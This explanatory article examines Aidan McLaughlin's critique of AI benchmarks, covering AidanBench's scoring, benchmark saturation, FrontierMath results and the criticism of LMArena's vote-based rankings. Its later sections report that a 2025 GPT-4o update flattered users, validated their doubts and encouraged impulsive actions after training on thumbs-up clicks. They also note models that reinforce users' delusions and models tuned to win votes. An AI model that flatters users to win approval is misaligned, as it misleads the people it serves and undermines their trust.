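# Aidan McLaughlin on benchmarks, saturation and how to evaluate frontier models

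## What does McLaughlin say is wrong with standard benchmarks?

Aidan McLaughlin is a reinforcement learning researcher at OpenAI and the lead author of AidanBench, a 2024 test of whether a language model can keep finding new, sensible answers to the same question. (Reinforcement learning has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behavior scored well.) His public criticism of AI testing starts with his view that models' scores on standard tests don't match the abilities people notice when they use those models.

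On a personal website, McLaughlin lists anonymous work from 2018 to 2020, including benchmarking, for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that learns by playing against itself. McLaughlin also led Topology, a research company that runs an investment fund focused on artificial general intelligence, and created AidanBench with James Campbell and Anuja Uppuluri. McLaughlin now helps build models that are ranked on benchmarks, working at OpenAI on post-training, the stage after a model's initial learning from text that shapes how it behaves, and claims a part in training GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.5. The two texts that contain most of McLaughlin's argument date from 2024, and the longer one still has a Topology byline.

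A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. MMLU, for instance, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from college physics to professional law. GPQA has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to answer even with a web search. Both come with an answer key, so a program can mark thousands of answers in minutes and anyone can repeat the test, but this requires every question to have one right answer.

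A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer reliably distinguish the best models, usually because they all score near the maximum. Mode collapse is a fault in which a model gives the same few answers repeatedly. For example, a request for ten story ideas might produce only three distinct ideas, reworded to make ten. A test that asks each question once and grades one reply will never detect this.

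### Competent models with poor scores

McLaughlin's 2024 introduction to AidanBench opens with the remark that some models "feel competent despite under-scoring" on MMLU, GPQA, MATH (a set of competition problems) and NIAH ("needle in a haystack", where the model must find a planted sentence in a long text). The remark is an impression from using many models, with no measurements to support it. McLaughlin gives it as the reason for building a new test meant to reward creativity, reliability, attention to context and instruction following.

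Critics of benchmarks often treat several complaints as one. Some object that scores bunch at the top and no longer separate the best models. Others object that tests reward a narrow skill, typically solving problems with a checkable answer, and overrate any model that a company has trained hard on that skill. Still others say that tests leave out creativity and judgment altogether. A benchmark can have one of these problems without the others; for example, it might separate the models well while measuring something nobody cares about.

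*AidanBench*, a paper by McLaughlin, Uppuluri and colleagues for a 2024 workshop at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, makes only the complaint about missing abilities in its introduction. The introduction doesn't mention bunching, and its opening remark fits badly with that idea, because a model can under-score only on a test where scores still differ. The paper contrasts its questions with "benchmarks with clear-cut answers" and reports that its scores correlate weakly with existing tests. One would expect a weak correlation if the standard tests miss something, but also if AidanBench measured mostly noise, so the correlation alone is not enough to support the complaint.

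Some support comes from researchers with no stake in AidanBench. In *Assessing the Creativity of Large Language Models*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) distinguish convergent thinking, which means finding the single correct answer to a constrained problem, from divergent thinking, which means producing many different responses to an open-ended task. They found only a weak correlation (0.18) between models' scores for generating scientific ideas and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

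### The essay on reasoning models

McLaughlin's complaint about narrow skill comes from *The problem with OpenAI's o1 reasoners*, a longer piece from November 2024 that is more about training than testing. OpenAI had recently released o1, the first of its "reasoners", which are models that work through a problem at length before they answer. McLaughlin thought they were the most exciting models since GPT-4, but also that they "suck on problems you should care about".

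McLaughlin's argument starts with reinforcement learning, which works best where reward is clear and frequent, as in chess. Most of what people do offers no such reward. In high school, McLaughlin wondered how to train an agent to write philosophy essays, and realized that an agent rewarded with a teacher's grades could never surpass the teacher. Some language tasks are easy to check, though. A Python program runs or fails, the proof language Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and old exams have answer keys. McLaughlin said he was guessing, but he thought OpenAI had made o1 by rewarding correct answers to questions of this kind.

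The argument then depends on whether the skill transfers, and McLaughlin wrote that "o1-style reasoners do not meaningfully generalize beyond their training." If so, an industry that builds better reasoners and gives up on larger models will leave AI at GPT-4's level in corporate strategy, career advice, poetry and comforting a hurt friend. McLaughlin added that even in programming, the best people exercise "aesthetic and conceptual taste" as well as writing fast code without bugs, a point that connects the essay to the complaint about missing judgment.

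McLaughlin does not spell out the implication for benchmarks, but it is easy to infer. An answer key lets a company train models on a subject and also lets an evaluator grade them on it. Standard tests will therefore concentrate on the subjects where reasoners improve fastest, and a rising average score will overstate how much the models have improved at everything else.

The evidence for failed transfer came from tests, which is a little awkward for a critic of benchmarks. In OpenAI's own comparison, o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o at personal writing and no better at editing text, though it cost six times as much. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, o1-preview did about as well as Gemma 27B, a small open model, and o1-mini about as well as the old GPT-3.5 Turbo. McLaughlin also compared the reasoning that DeepSeek's r1 produced while writing a haiku with that of Claude 3.5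 Haiku, an ordinary model told to think in steps, and could not tell them apart. This evidence covers only early models and a handful of tasks. McLaughlin also named o1-preview as a joint favorite and found it great on unfamiliar tasks. McLaughlin attributed this to the model's size, which OpenAI had not disclosed, but a reader less committed to the thesis might have counted it as evidence of transfer.

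A commenter who shared the essay that month, in *The problem with reasoners by Aidan McLaughin*, found it compelling but denied that the method needs easy verification. The commenter argued that training can advance as long as evaluating answers is marginally more reliable than guessing them, which may well be true of essays and advice. It was unclear whether this would be efficient enough to compete with larger models. Nathan Lambert, a post-training researcher, also disagreed with McLaughlin, who had quoted him on how heavy reinforcement learning makes a model worse "at normal things". In Interconnects' *Why reasoning models will generalize*, published in January 2025, Lambert argued that the new models would spread beyond code and mathematics.

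Researchers were in a poor position to settle it. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that earlier work had evaluated such models on data from the same domains developers had used to train them, which is a version of the narrow-skill complaint. *The promise of reasoning models*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, came close to McLaughlin's position. It forecast AIs that are "narrowly superhuman" at abstract tasks whose answers are easy to verify.

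The essay's boldest forecast was never cleanly tested. It applied only if companies abandoned larger models, and McLaughlin doubted at the time that GPT-4.5 would ever appear. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, credits the result to both pre-training (the initial learning from text) and reinforcement learning. If such a model gives better career advice than GPT-4 did, nobody outside the company can tell which of the two caused the improvement.

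### Do scores bunch at the top?

McLaughlin says much less about bunching. The essay mentions it once, when he observes that large models are hard to justify "when benchmark performance is similar". The claim is common elsewhere, though, and *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tests it on 60 text benchmarks, mostly taken from the reports that major developers publish with their models.

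Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in that gap. Write *s*₁ and *s*₅ for the two scores, as fractions, and *n* for the number of questions. The uncertainty is

$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

and the index is

$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta}\right)^2\right]$$

An index near 1 means the gap between the top models is too small to distinguish from noise, and an index near 0 means the test still separates them. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The uncertainty is about 3.4 percentage points, more than three times the gap, so the index is 0.92. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

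The figure of 29 depends a good deal on the choice of formula for sampling error. The usual formula divides by *n*, the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. This treats the 500 questions of MATH-500 as if there were about 22. With all 500 counted, the same scores give an index of roughly 0.14, which is in the researchers' low band. When they switched to the usual formula as a sensitivity check, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. The ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), so the study can still be trusted on which tests are more saturated than others.

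A high index also does not always mean that models have mastered the task. LiveBench, whose makers regularly refresh its questions, had an index of 0.99 while the leading models were stuck near 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a better kind of model may end it. In a conference talk on the work, Akhtar and Reuel cite the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Humanity's Last Exam, a newer collection of expert questions, had an index of only 0.22, with more than 11 points between first and fifth place.

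Age and size were the factors most consistently linked to how well a benchmark resisted saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this difference alone is not statistically significant. Tests with more questions held up better. Tests put together by experts also held up better when Akhtar and colleagues compared them with others of similar age, but they caution that age still affects the comparison, and MATH-500 was itself put together by experts. Hiding the test questions made no visible difference, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks had private test sets, so this is weak evidence against keeping questions private.

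They found no advantage for "open-ended" formats either, but they use the term for any test where the model writes out its answer instead of picking an option. That includes MATH-500, where each problem has one right answer. McLaughlin's open-ended questions, like those in AidanBench, have many acceptable answers and no key, and the comparison of formats does not isolate questions like that.

### The case of FrontierMath

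FrontierMath, one of the 60, shows how quickly models can saturate a hard test. Epoch AI built it from extremely difficult mathematics problems, with the hardest in Tier 4. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% and now "saturates" the tier.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an audit found errors in 42% of the original problems, and the corrected set that Epoch released in June 2026 raised all models' scores but left the rankings mostly unchanged. Some of the rise from 5% is therefore due to corrections to the test.

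There was also reason to worry about leaks, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and holds 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, with solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 38% on Tier 4, solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. The difference is not statistically significant, but it is the opposite of what cheating would produce. This check covers GPT-5.4 Pro, not Astra.

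Better evidence that the progress is real comes from outside the benchmark. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports Astra's new results on decades-old open problems, in fields from high-dimensional geometry to coding theory. Nobody had the answers to these problems, so leaked answers can't explain the results. Akhtar and colleagues write that when a valid test saturates, the most likely reason may be that models have learned to do what it tests. A saturated benchmark can no longer rank the leading models, but it may still have measured the right thing.

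Mathematics has not run out of harder questions either. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom assembled 68 problems that were still open in August 2026 and gave each AI a budget of $300 per problem. Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. A computer can check the answers to all of these problems, and McLaughlin had already conceded in 2024 that models might solve problems of this kind. The successors of o1 might "crack Millennium Prize Problems", the famous questions that carry a million-dollar reward, McLaughlin wrote, but without larger models "that may be all".

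## How does AidanBench test for creativity?

There is no answer key for a question like "Why did Rome fall?", whereas a computer can check a proof. So AidanBench asks a model the same question repeatedly and measures how long it can continue before it repeats itself or stops making sense. No human grades the answers, so anyone can rerun the test, as with MMLU.

### The procedure

The first version, from 2024, has 25 questions. McLaughlin wanted them to be open-ended but still "demand concrete answers". Some ask for an invention, such as a new musical instrument or a sport that combines three existing ones. Others ask for a cause of the First World War, a solution to Los Angeles traffic or a way to use oregano. For each question, a program repeats these steps:

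1. It sends the model the question and asks for a single brief sentence. From the second round on, it also includes a numbered list of the model's earlier answers and demands one that is not on the list.
2. It sends the question and the new answer to a judge model, a language model that grades other models' answers. The judge scores the answer for coherence, and a very low score ends the run.
3. It converts the answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and compares this with the embeddings of the earlier answers. If the new answer is too close to any of them, the run ends.
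4. If the answer passes both checks, the program adds it to the list and starts again.

The judge receives only the latest answer, so it can't judge whether the idea is new. The program also sets the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero. The model therefore gives roughly its most likely reply every time, and only the list of answers to avoid changes between rounds.

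The comparison in step 3 uses cosine similarity. Picture each embedding as an arrow whose direction represents the meaning of the text. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, which means the embedding model finds nothing in common between the texts. The novelty of an answer is 1 minus its highest similarity to any earlier answer:

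$$\text{novelty} = 1 - \max_{i}\,\frac{e_{\text{new}} \cdot e_i}{\lVert e_{\text{new}}\rVert\,\lVert e_i\rVert}$$

Here *e*ₙₑw is the embedding of the new answer and each *e*ᵢ is that of an earlier one. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. Because the formula uses the highest similarity and not the average, an answer that differs from 30 earlier ones but nearly copies the 31st counts as a repeat. There are no earlier answers to compare the first one with, so its novelty is 1.

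One of the 25 questions is "How might you use a brick and a blanket?" A run might go like this, with invented similarities:

| Answer | Similarity to each earlier answer | Novelty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrap the brick in the blanket to make a soft doorstop. | none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Heat the brick by a fire and roll it in the blanket to warm a bed. | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| Hold down a picnic blanket with the brick on a windy day. | 0.52, 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.75 |
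| Use the brick to stop the blanket blowing away at the beach. | 0.50, 0.66, 0.93 | 0.07 | run ends |

The fourth answer makes perfect sense but repeats the picnic idea. Its novelty is below the first version's minimum of 0.1, so it adds nothing to the score, and the model gets 1.75 for the question. The model's final score is the sum of its scores on all 25 questions.

### Two ways of scoring

McLaughlin and colleagues later changed the judge, both limits and the scoring rule.

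| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | GPT-4o-mini | o1-mini |
| Coherence that ends a run | 3 or less out of 10 | 15 or less out of 100 |
| Novelty that ends a run | below 0.1 | 0.15 or less |
| Score | sum of novelties | number of valid answers |

The later limits demand more novelty and, on paper, less coherence, though the two judges may not use their scales in the same way.

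Counting answers instead of summing their novelties can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A gives three very different answers, with novelties of 1, 0.8 and 0.8, while model B gives five that are closer together, with novelties of 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. Model A wins by sum, 2.6 to 2.2, but model B wins by count, 5 to 3. The sum favors large differences between answers, while the count favors giving many answers, because one that barely clears the limit is worth as much as one that is completely different. It's not obvious which is closer to creativity. The count is easier to interpret, but it depends more on where the limit is, since an answer with a novelty of 0.16 earns a full point and one with 0.14 earns nothing.

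Both versions end a run at the first bad answer, which makes the score very sensitive to small differences in reliability. If a model has a fixed chance *p* of failing in each round, it will average (1 − *p*)/*p* valid answers. That comes to 49 answers at a failure rate of 2%, and 99 at a rate of 1%. A model that slips half as often therefore gets about twice the score, even if its ideas are no more original. (In reality the chance of failure probably rises as a model uses up its ideas, which would weaken the effect.)

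This partly fits the stated aim, because McLaughlin and colleagues set out to test reliability as well as creativity. But AidanBench produces one number for both. A model that overlooks the fortieth item on its list ends its run the same way as one that has run out of ideas.

### The rankings

In McLaughlin's first results, Mistral Large 2 came first, scoring 25% higher than the runner-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o did much worse than similarly priced models, and worse than the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, which rivaled the far more expensive Llama 3.1 405B. The scores correlated only weakly with LMArena, a leaderboard built from users' votes. The results date from 24 July 2024 or later, because the French company Mistral released Mistral Large 2 that day. Willison's *Mistral Large 2* gives the model's size as 123 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), less than a third the size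 of Llama 3.1 405B, which had come out a day earlier.

GPT-4o-mini was one of the models tested and also the judge, so it graded the coherence of its own answers. The minimum coherence score was low enough that this probably gave it little advantage.

Chance is a bigger worry. If the risk of failure were the same in every round, the standard deviation of a run's length would be about equal to its mean. An average over 25 questions would then have a standard error of roughly 20%, and the gap between two similar models would have one of about 28%, more than Mistral's lead. This estimate is rough, since the first version summed novelties and gave every model the same questions, and the real uncertainty may well be smaller. But the code runs each question only once, so we can't tell from its results how much a score would change on a second try.

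Newer data suggest that a few questions can determine a ranking. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026), Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues adapted the later version of AidanBench to 155 science questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force or deliver gene-editing tools to particular cells, and tested 30 variants of 19 models. The strongest models produced many ideas on some questions and very few on others, and much of their lead came from the exceptionally long runs.

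One remedy would be a Borda count, which ranks the models on each question separately and gives them points for their rank. GISAXS's *AI benchmarks*, an online reading list, records this suggestion next to AidanBench's leaderboard. If model A gives 10 valid answers to each of three questions and model B gives 5, 5 and 60, model B wins on the total, 70 to 30. Model A wins the Borda count because it beats model B on two of the three questions.

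The AidanBench paper was part of the Language Gamification Workshop, held in Vancouver on 14 December 2024. According to GISAXS, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and two models code-named Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha joined the leaderboard in April 2025. The *o1* page on AI Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1 in first place with 6,117. That score is undated, but the page includes a result from 16 June 2025, so the listing is at least that recent. The ranking is still old, as o1 came out 21 months before GPT-6 Astra, and the score can't be compared with the first results, which used a different scoring rule.

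o1's first place fits poorly with McLaughlin's essay on why reasoners fail to generalize. The essay was about the earlier o1-preview and o1-mini, but other reasoning models also do well. Mathur and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 18 valid ideas per science question when it answered directly, and between 31 and 35 when it reasoned first. The comparison is clean because the underlying model is the same. OpenAI's o3, another reasoning model, averaged about 25, compared with about 10 for GPT-4o.

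Their explanation is that a reasoning model can propose several ideas and remove the repetitive or incoherent ones before it replies. If so, the result is weaker evidence against the essay than it first appears. A model can check whether an idea is already on the list, so AidanBench is partly a task with a checkable answer, and skill at avoiding repeats need not carry over to poetry or career advice. But this also makes AidanBench a weaker test of the abilities that McLaughlin said standard benchmarks miss.

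### What the score captures

Mathur and colleagues provide good evidence that AidanBench scores are not mostly noise, despite their weak correlation with standard tests. Across the models they tested, the average number of answers on AidanBench had a correlation of 0.76 with the average number on their science questions. Some trait of the models therefore affects both scores, but it need not be creativity. The two tests share a procedure, and a model that varied its wording enough to get past the embedding comparison would do well on both.

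The models also ranked differently on the two tests. OpenAI's models did well on the general questions but seemed to level off on the scientific ones, while Anthropic's did better on science than their general scores would predict. A high AidanBench score therefore does not reliably predict which model will have the most ideas in a specialist field.

The judge applies only a minimum standard of coherence. In the first version, it is told to check whether an answer makes sense and is not "nonsensical or implausible". Any score from 4 to 10 lets the run continue. An ordinary answer, such as a doorstop, counts as much as a brilliant one if the model has not already given it, so a model with a large supply of varied but dull answers will do well. By contrast, *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) looks for answers that are both distinct and of high quality.

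The essayist Gwern, in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, proposes several tests of what he calls "creative stamina" and notes that one of them resembles AidanBench. In that test, a model writes a story, summarizes it in one line, and then must write another story unlike any summarized so far. For a closely related task, in which a model repeatedly edits the same text, Gwern suggests also grading the final text for quality. A similar quality grade in AidanBench would expose a model that keeps going only by giving worse answers.

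One-sentence replies limit the test further. A model can suggest "a city run by lottery" as an alternative to democracy without ever having to explain how the lottery would work. Several questions also depend more on knowledge than invention. A model that knows historians' explanations for the fall of Rome can list them one by one.

Three of the 25 questions are arithmetic. They ask for a point inside the unit circle, a pair of positive numbers that satisfies 2*x* + 3*y* < 10, and a number between π and 4. Each has infinitely many correct answers, and it takes no imagination to answer the last by counting upward from 3.15. The embedding comparison could stop a model from doing this forever, because it compares the text of the answers and not their mathematical content. "3.15" and "3.16" are almost identical as text, so the program may well treat the second as a repeat. A model might then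 do better by rephrasing its sentences than by finding new numbers.

Ordinary questions also have this problem, but to a lesser degree. A reworded idea can pass as new, and two different ideas can look alike because they share vocabulary. Mathur and colleagues therefore added a second novelty check to their own test by having the judge model also rate how similar each answer is to the earlier ones.

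Distance between embeddings is not a sign of ability either. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) discusses Hivemind, a test that measures the average embedding distance between a model's answers to everyday requests. Models that did better on MMLU-Pro tended to do worse on Hivemind, with a correlation of −0.59. Capable models may repeat themselves more, or weak models may score highly by giving off-topic answers. AidanBench's judge screens out off-topic answers only when they are bad enough to score below the minimum.

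McLaughlin and colleagues also designed the benchmark to penalize mode collapse, but it can miss one form of it. A model might suggest the same theme to every person who asks once, in a new conversation, about a party for firefighters. That model could still score well if it has other ideas when pressed, because AidanBench shows it its earlier answers and tells it to avoid them. The test measures whether a model can produce variety on demand, not whether it does so unprompted.

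### Does having no maximum prevent saturation?

McLaughlin and colleagues present the lack of a score ceiling as an advantage, and Mathur and colleagues kept this feature in their own test to avoid artificial saturation. Having no ceiling removes the most common cause of saturation, because a better model can always give one more answer.

However, scores can bunch for other reasons. LiveBench's, for example, bunched well below the maximum. On the science questions, o3's scores hardly changed between its low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. Some bunching is expected among three settings of the same model, but Claude scored higher, so o3 had not reached any limit of the test.

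AidanBench may also have limits that aren't part of its scoring rule. Every new answer has to be a minimum distance from all the others, which limits how many sensible answers a question about oregano can have. Nobody knows what that limit is. Long runs also become expensive, because the program sends the whole list of earlier answers again in every round. Collecting *n* answers requires sending *n*(*n* − 1)/2 earlier ones in total, counting repeats, which is 4,950 for a run of 100 and 499,500 for a run of 1,000.

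The judge's mistakes could cap scores below either of these limits. If it wrongly rejected one good answer in every hundred, even a model that never ran out of ideas would average only 99 valid answers, by the same formula as before. The strongest models would all end up near the same score, separated mainly by luck. A more accurate judge would raise the limit, but evaluators would have to rerun the old models before comparing them with new ones.

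## What does McLaughlin make of LMArena and ranking by votes?

Unlike AidanBench, which uses software for grading, LMArena relies on votes from the public. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. McLaughlin's 2024 introduction to AidanBench calls the leaderboard "Lmsys", after the group that then ran it. The project began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026.

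### From votes to ratings

Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair to those that happened to face strong opponents. As Arena's *FAQ* explains, the leaderboard instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. Each model gets a rating *R*, and the chance that voters prefer model A to model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

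Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. A 100-point lead raises the chance to about 64%, so the lower-rated model still wins more than a third of the time. A computer looks for the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. Suppose model A wins 64% of its votes against a model rated 1,000, while model B wins only half of its votes against a model rated 1,200. A gets 1,100 and B gets 1,200, although B loses more often.

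Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) found that this method could be accurate only when every model had taken part in a similar number of comparisons. Otherwise a new model could look stronger than it was. LMArena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, describes a correction that weights votes according to how often the site shows each model. This can remove a bias, but a model with few votes still has an uncertain rating. Since November 2025, Arena has also published the best and worst rank each model could plausibly have.

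### A correlation of 0.188

McLaughlin presented the weak correlation between AidanBench scores and LMArena ratings, 0.188, as a notable finding. Squaring that figure shows that a straight-line relationship with LMArena ratings accounts for about 3.5% of the variation in AidanBench scores, so a model's LMArena rating is almost useless for predicting its AidanBench score.

The comparison covered few models, though. With 20 models, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.28 to 0.58, which includes both no relationship and a fairly strong one. Even a precise figure could not show which measure is better, because each could accurately measure something different.

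AidanBench and LMArena gave very different results for GPT-4o. McLaughlin's summary says that AidanBench "reveals poor GPT-4o performance", but the model had topped LMArena with record scores after its release in May 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. The word "reveals" suggests that McLaughlin trusted AidanBench over the voters, but he gave no argument for doing so.

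The Journal's report partly supports him. People who worked on GPT-4o told the newspaper that early versions, trained heavily on users' preferences, barely improved on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LMArena. Voters were evidently responding to something other than those skills, though this is not evidence about creativity.

There is little record of McLaughlin's opinion of LMArena beyond this comparison. There may be passing remarks among McLaughlin's posts on X, which number more than 16,000 according to the archive SuperX. McLaughlin does not argue against ranking by votes in the 2024 text, and the detailed criticism comes from other people.

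### Private tests and unequal data

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analyzed data from 2 million LMArena contests and audited 243 models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed that Cohere's experience there had prompted the study.

They objected most strongly to private testing. A company could enter many versions of an unreleased model under code names, see how each scored, and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 in a single month before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, some would have scored higher by luck. A rating based on 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of roughly 11 points, so the best of 27 identical models would be rated about 22 points too high. It would then appear to win 53% of the time against an equally good opponent.

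LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. The same rough calculation gives 14 points for that case, so LMArena's estimate is plausible. LMArena also pointed out that a claimed boost of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation, and correctly added that any lucky advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

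But new votes don't remove the other advantage of choosing among 27 versions. If voters really like some versions more than others, the company can release the one they like best. LMArena's operators called this "a positive thing" in a statement quoted by The Decoder, but whether it is depends on whether voters prefer better answers. LMArena's first reply disappointed the programmer and blogger Simon Willison. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), he wanted the leaderboard to show how many versions a company had tried and how the rejected ones had scored.

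Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every private score and limit each company to, say, three versions at a time. LMArena's current policy does neither. It still allows several private versions and gives their results only to the company, but it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release.

The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was a secret privilege. LMArena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any company could ask for tests. But it also promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that companies could test several variants, which suggests the old version was unclear. LMArena noted that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues said Cohere had done no private testing before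 entering models as part of their study.

They also complained about how the data from LMArena's contests was distributed. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% combined. LMArena accused them of undercounting open models, whose share it put at 40.9%. The two estimates are closer if we add the 8.9% that Singh and colleagues list separately for fully open-source models, which brings their total to 38.6%. LMArena also said that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest companies had many of the best models.

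A larger share of the data matters because companies can train on it. When Singh and colleagues raised the proportion of LMArena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that a judge model grades ArenaHard, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters. The objection is fair about the size of the effect, but it would be surprising if training on voters' requests and choices gave no advantage with voters.

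The study also found that LMArena had quietly retired 205 of the 243 models, though its official list of retired models contained only 47. LMArena no longer tests retired models against new opponents or on new kinds of requests, which makes their old ratings harder to compare with current ones. It now publishes a list of every model it has retired from voting.

### The customized Llama 4

The clearest case of a company tuning a model for LMArena came in April 2025, when Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the public release. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena called the entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and criticized Meta for not making this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests and added the public version to the leaderboard. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on a podcast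 quoted by Willison (2025) that the released model had no such tuning and was therefore "further down".

LMArena then tightened its rules. A company that wants a leaderboard score before a model's release must now confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and LMArena removes the entry if the released model is different. The April 2026 version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also let companies choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The current version omits the sentence that allowed this.

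These rules stop a company from showing voters one model and selling another, but not from tuning the model it sells to win votes. LMArena also has a financial interest in good relations with the companies it ranks, because it sells them evaluations. That business reached $100 million in annualized revenue in June 2026, eight months after its launch, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026). By then LMArena had more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes (Arena, 2026). There is no evidence that the income has affected the ratings, and LMArena has published the code that computes them, along with some of the votes.

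### Do voters reward persuasion and flattery?

A more basic objection is that votes may reward the more persuasive answer. People usually don't know the answer to a question they ask, so they may have to pick the reply that sounds right. Supporters of this idea note that ratings rose faster in 2025 than earlier trends had predicted. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, was about 70 points above the trend for its release date, and it did badly on tests of whether models reinforce users' delusions. But reasoning models spread during the same period, and LMArena changed its methods, so the faster rise is weak evidence of persuasion.

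Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a similar voting study, provides better evidence on flattery. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, had 23,707 people in Britain and the United States talk to pairs of anonymous models and choose between them. The more effective answer won without help from length or flattery about 2.5 times as often as a less effective but longer or more flattering answer won.

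Flattery still helped a little. After Prolific controlled for each model's overall strength, an advantage of one standard deviation in flattery raised the odds of winning by 12%. That would raise a 50% chance of winning to 53%, a difference of about 20 points on LMArena's scale. The same advantage in substance raised the odds by 28%, or about 43 points. The point conversions are rough, because language models scored the conversations for flattery and Prolific's participants may vote differently from LMArena's visitors.

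LMArena can adjust its ratings for style by adding terms to the formula, which works for features that a program can count, such as length. Flattery is harder to adjust for. LMArena may also encourage it, because its voters judge the answers to their own requests. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested that flattery probably results when the same person does both, a remark that Lambert (2025) quotes in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* as a point about training.

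### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users excessively, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI had added a new reward to the model's training, based on users' clicks on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, the model generally did well on fixed tests of math, coding, chat and personality, but none specifically measured flattery. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style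 and did not name flattery as the problem. OpenAI went with the users' reaction and later said this was "the wrong call".

Lambert thinks the mistake was natural for engineers weighing many good measurements against a few people's unease. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release based on testers' judgment, even when the measurements look good.

The episode supports McLaughlin's complaint that standard tests miss things people notice. But the early users' ratings didn't reveal the problem either, and the public noticed it within days. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A vote on LMArena is also short-term feedback, because it records which answer someone preferred at the time. A person who enjoys one flattering reply may tire of flattery after many more.

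The thumbs-up clicks came from ChatGPT, not LMArena, so the episode is only indirect evidence about the leaderboard. But according to the Journal report reproduced by Low, OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o on side-by-side choices made by ChatGPT users, much like LMArena's contests. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was still urging staff to make "better use of user signals" and get to the top of LMArena. Altman's instruction isn't evidence of McLaughlin's opinion.

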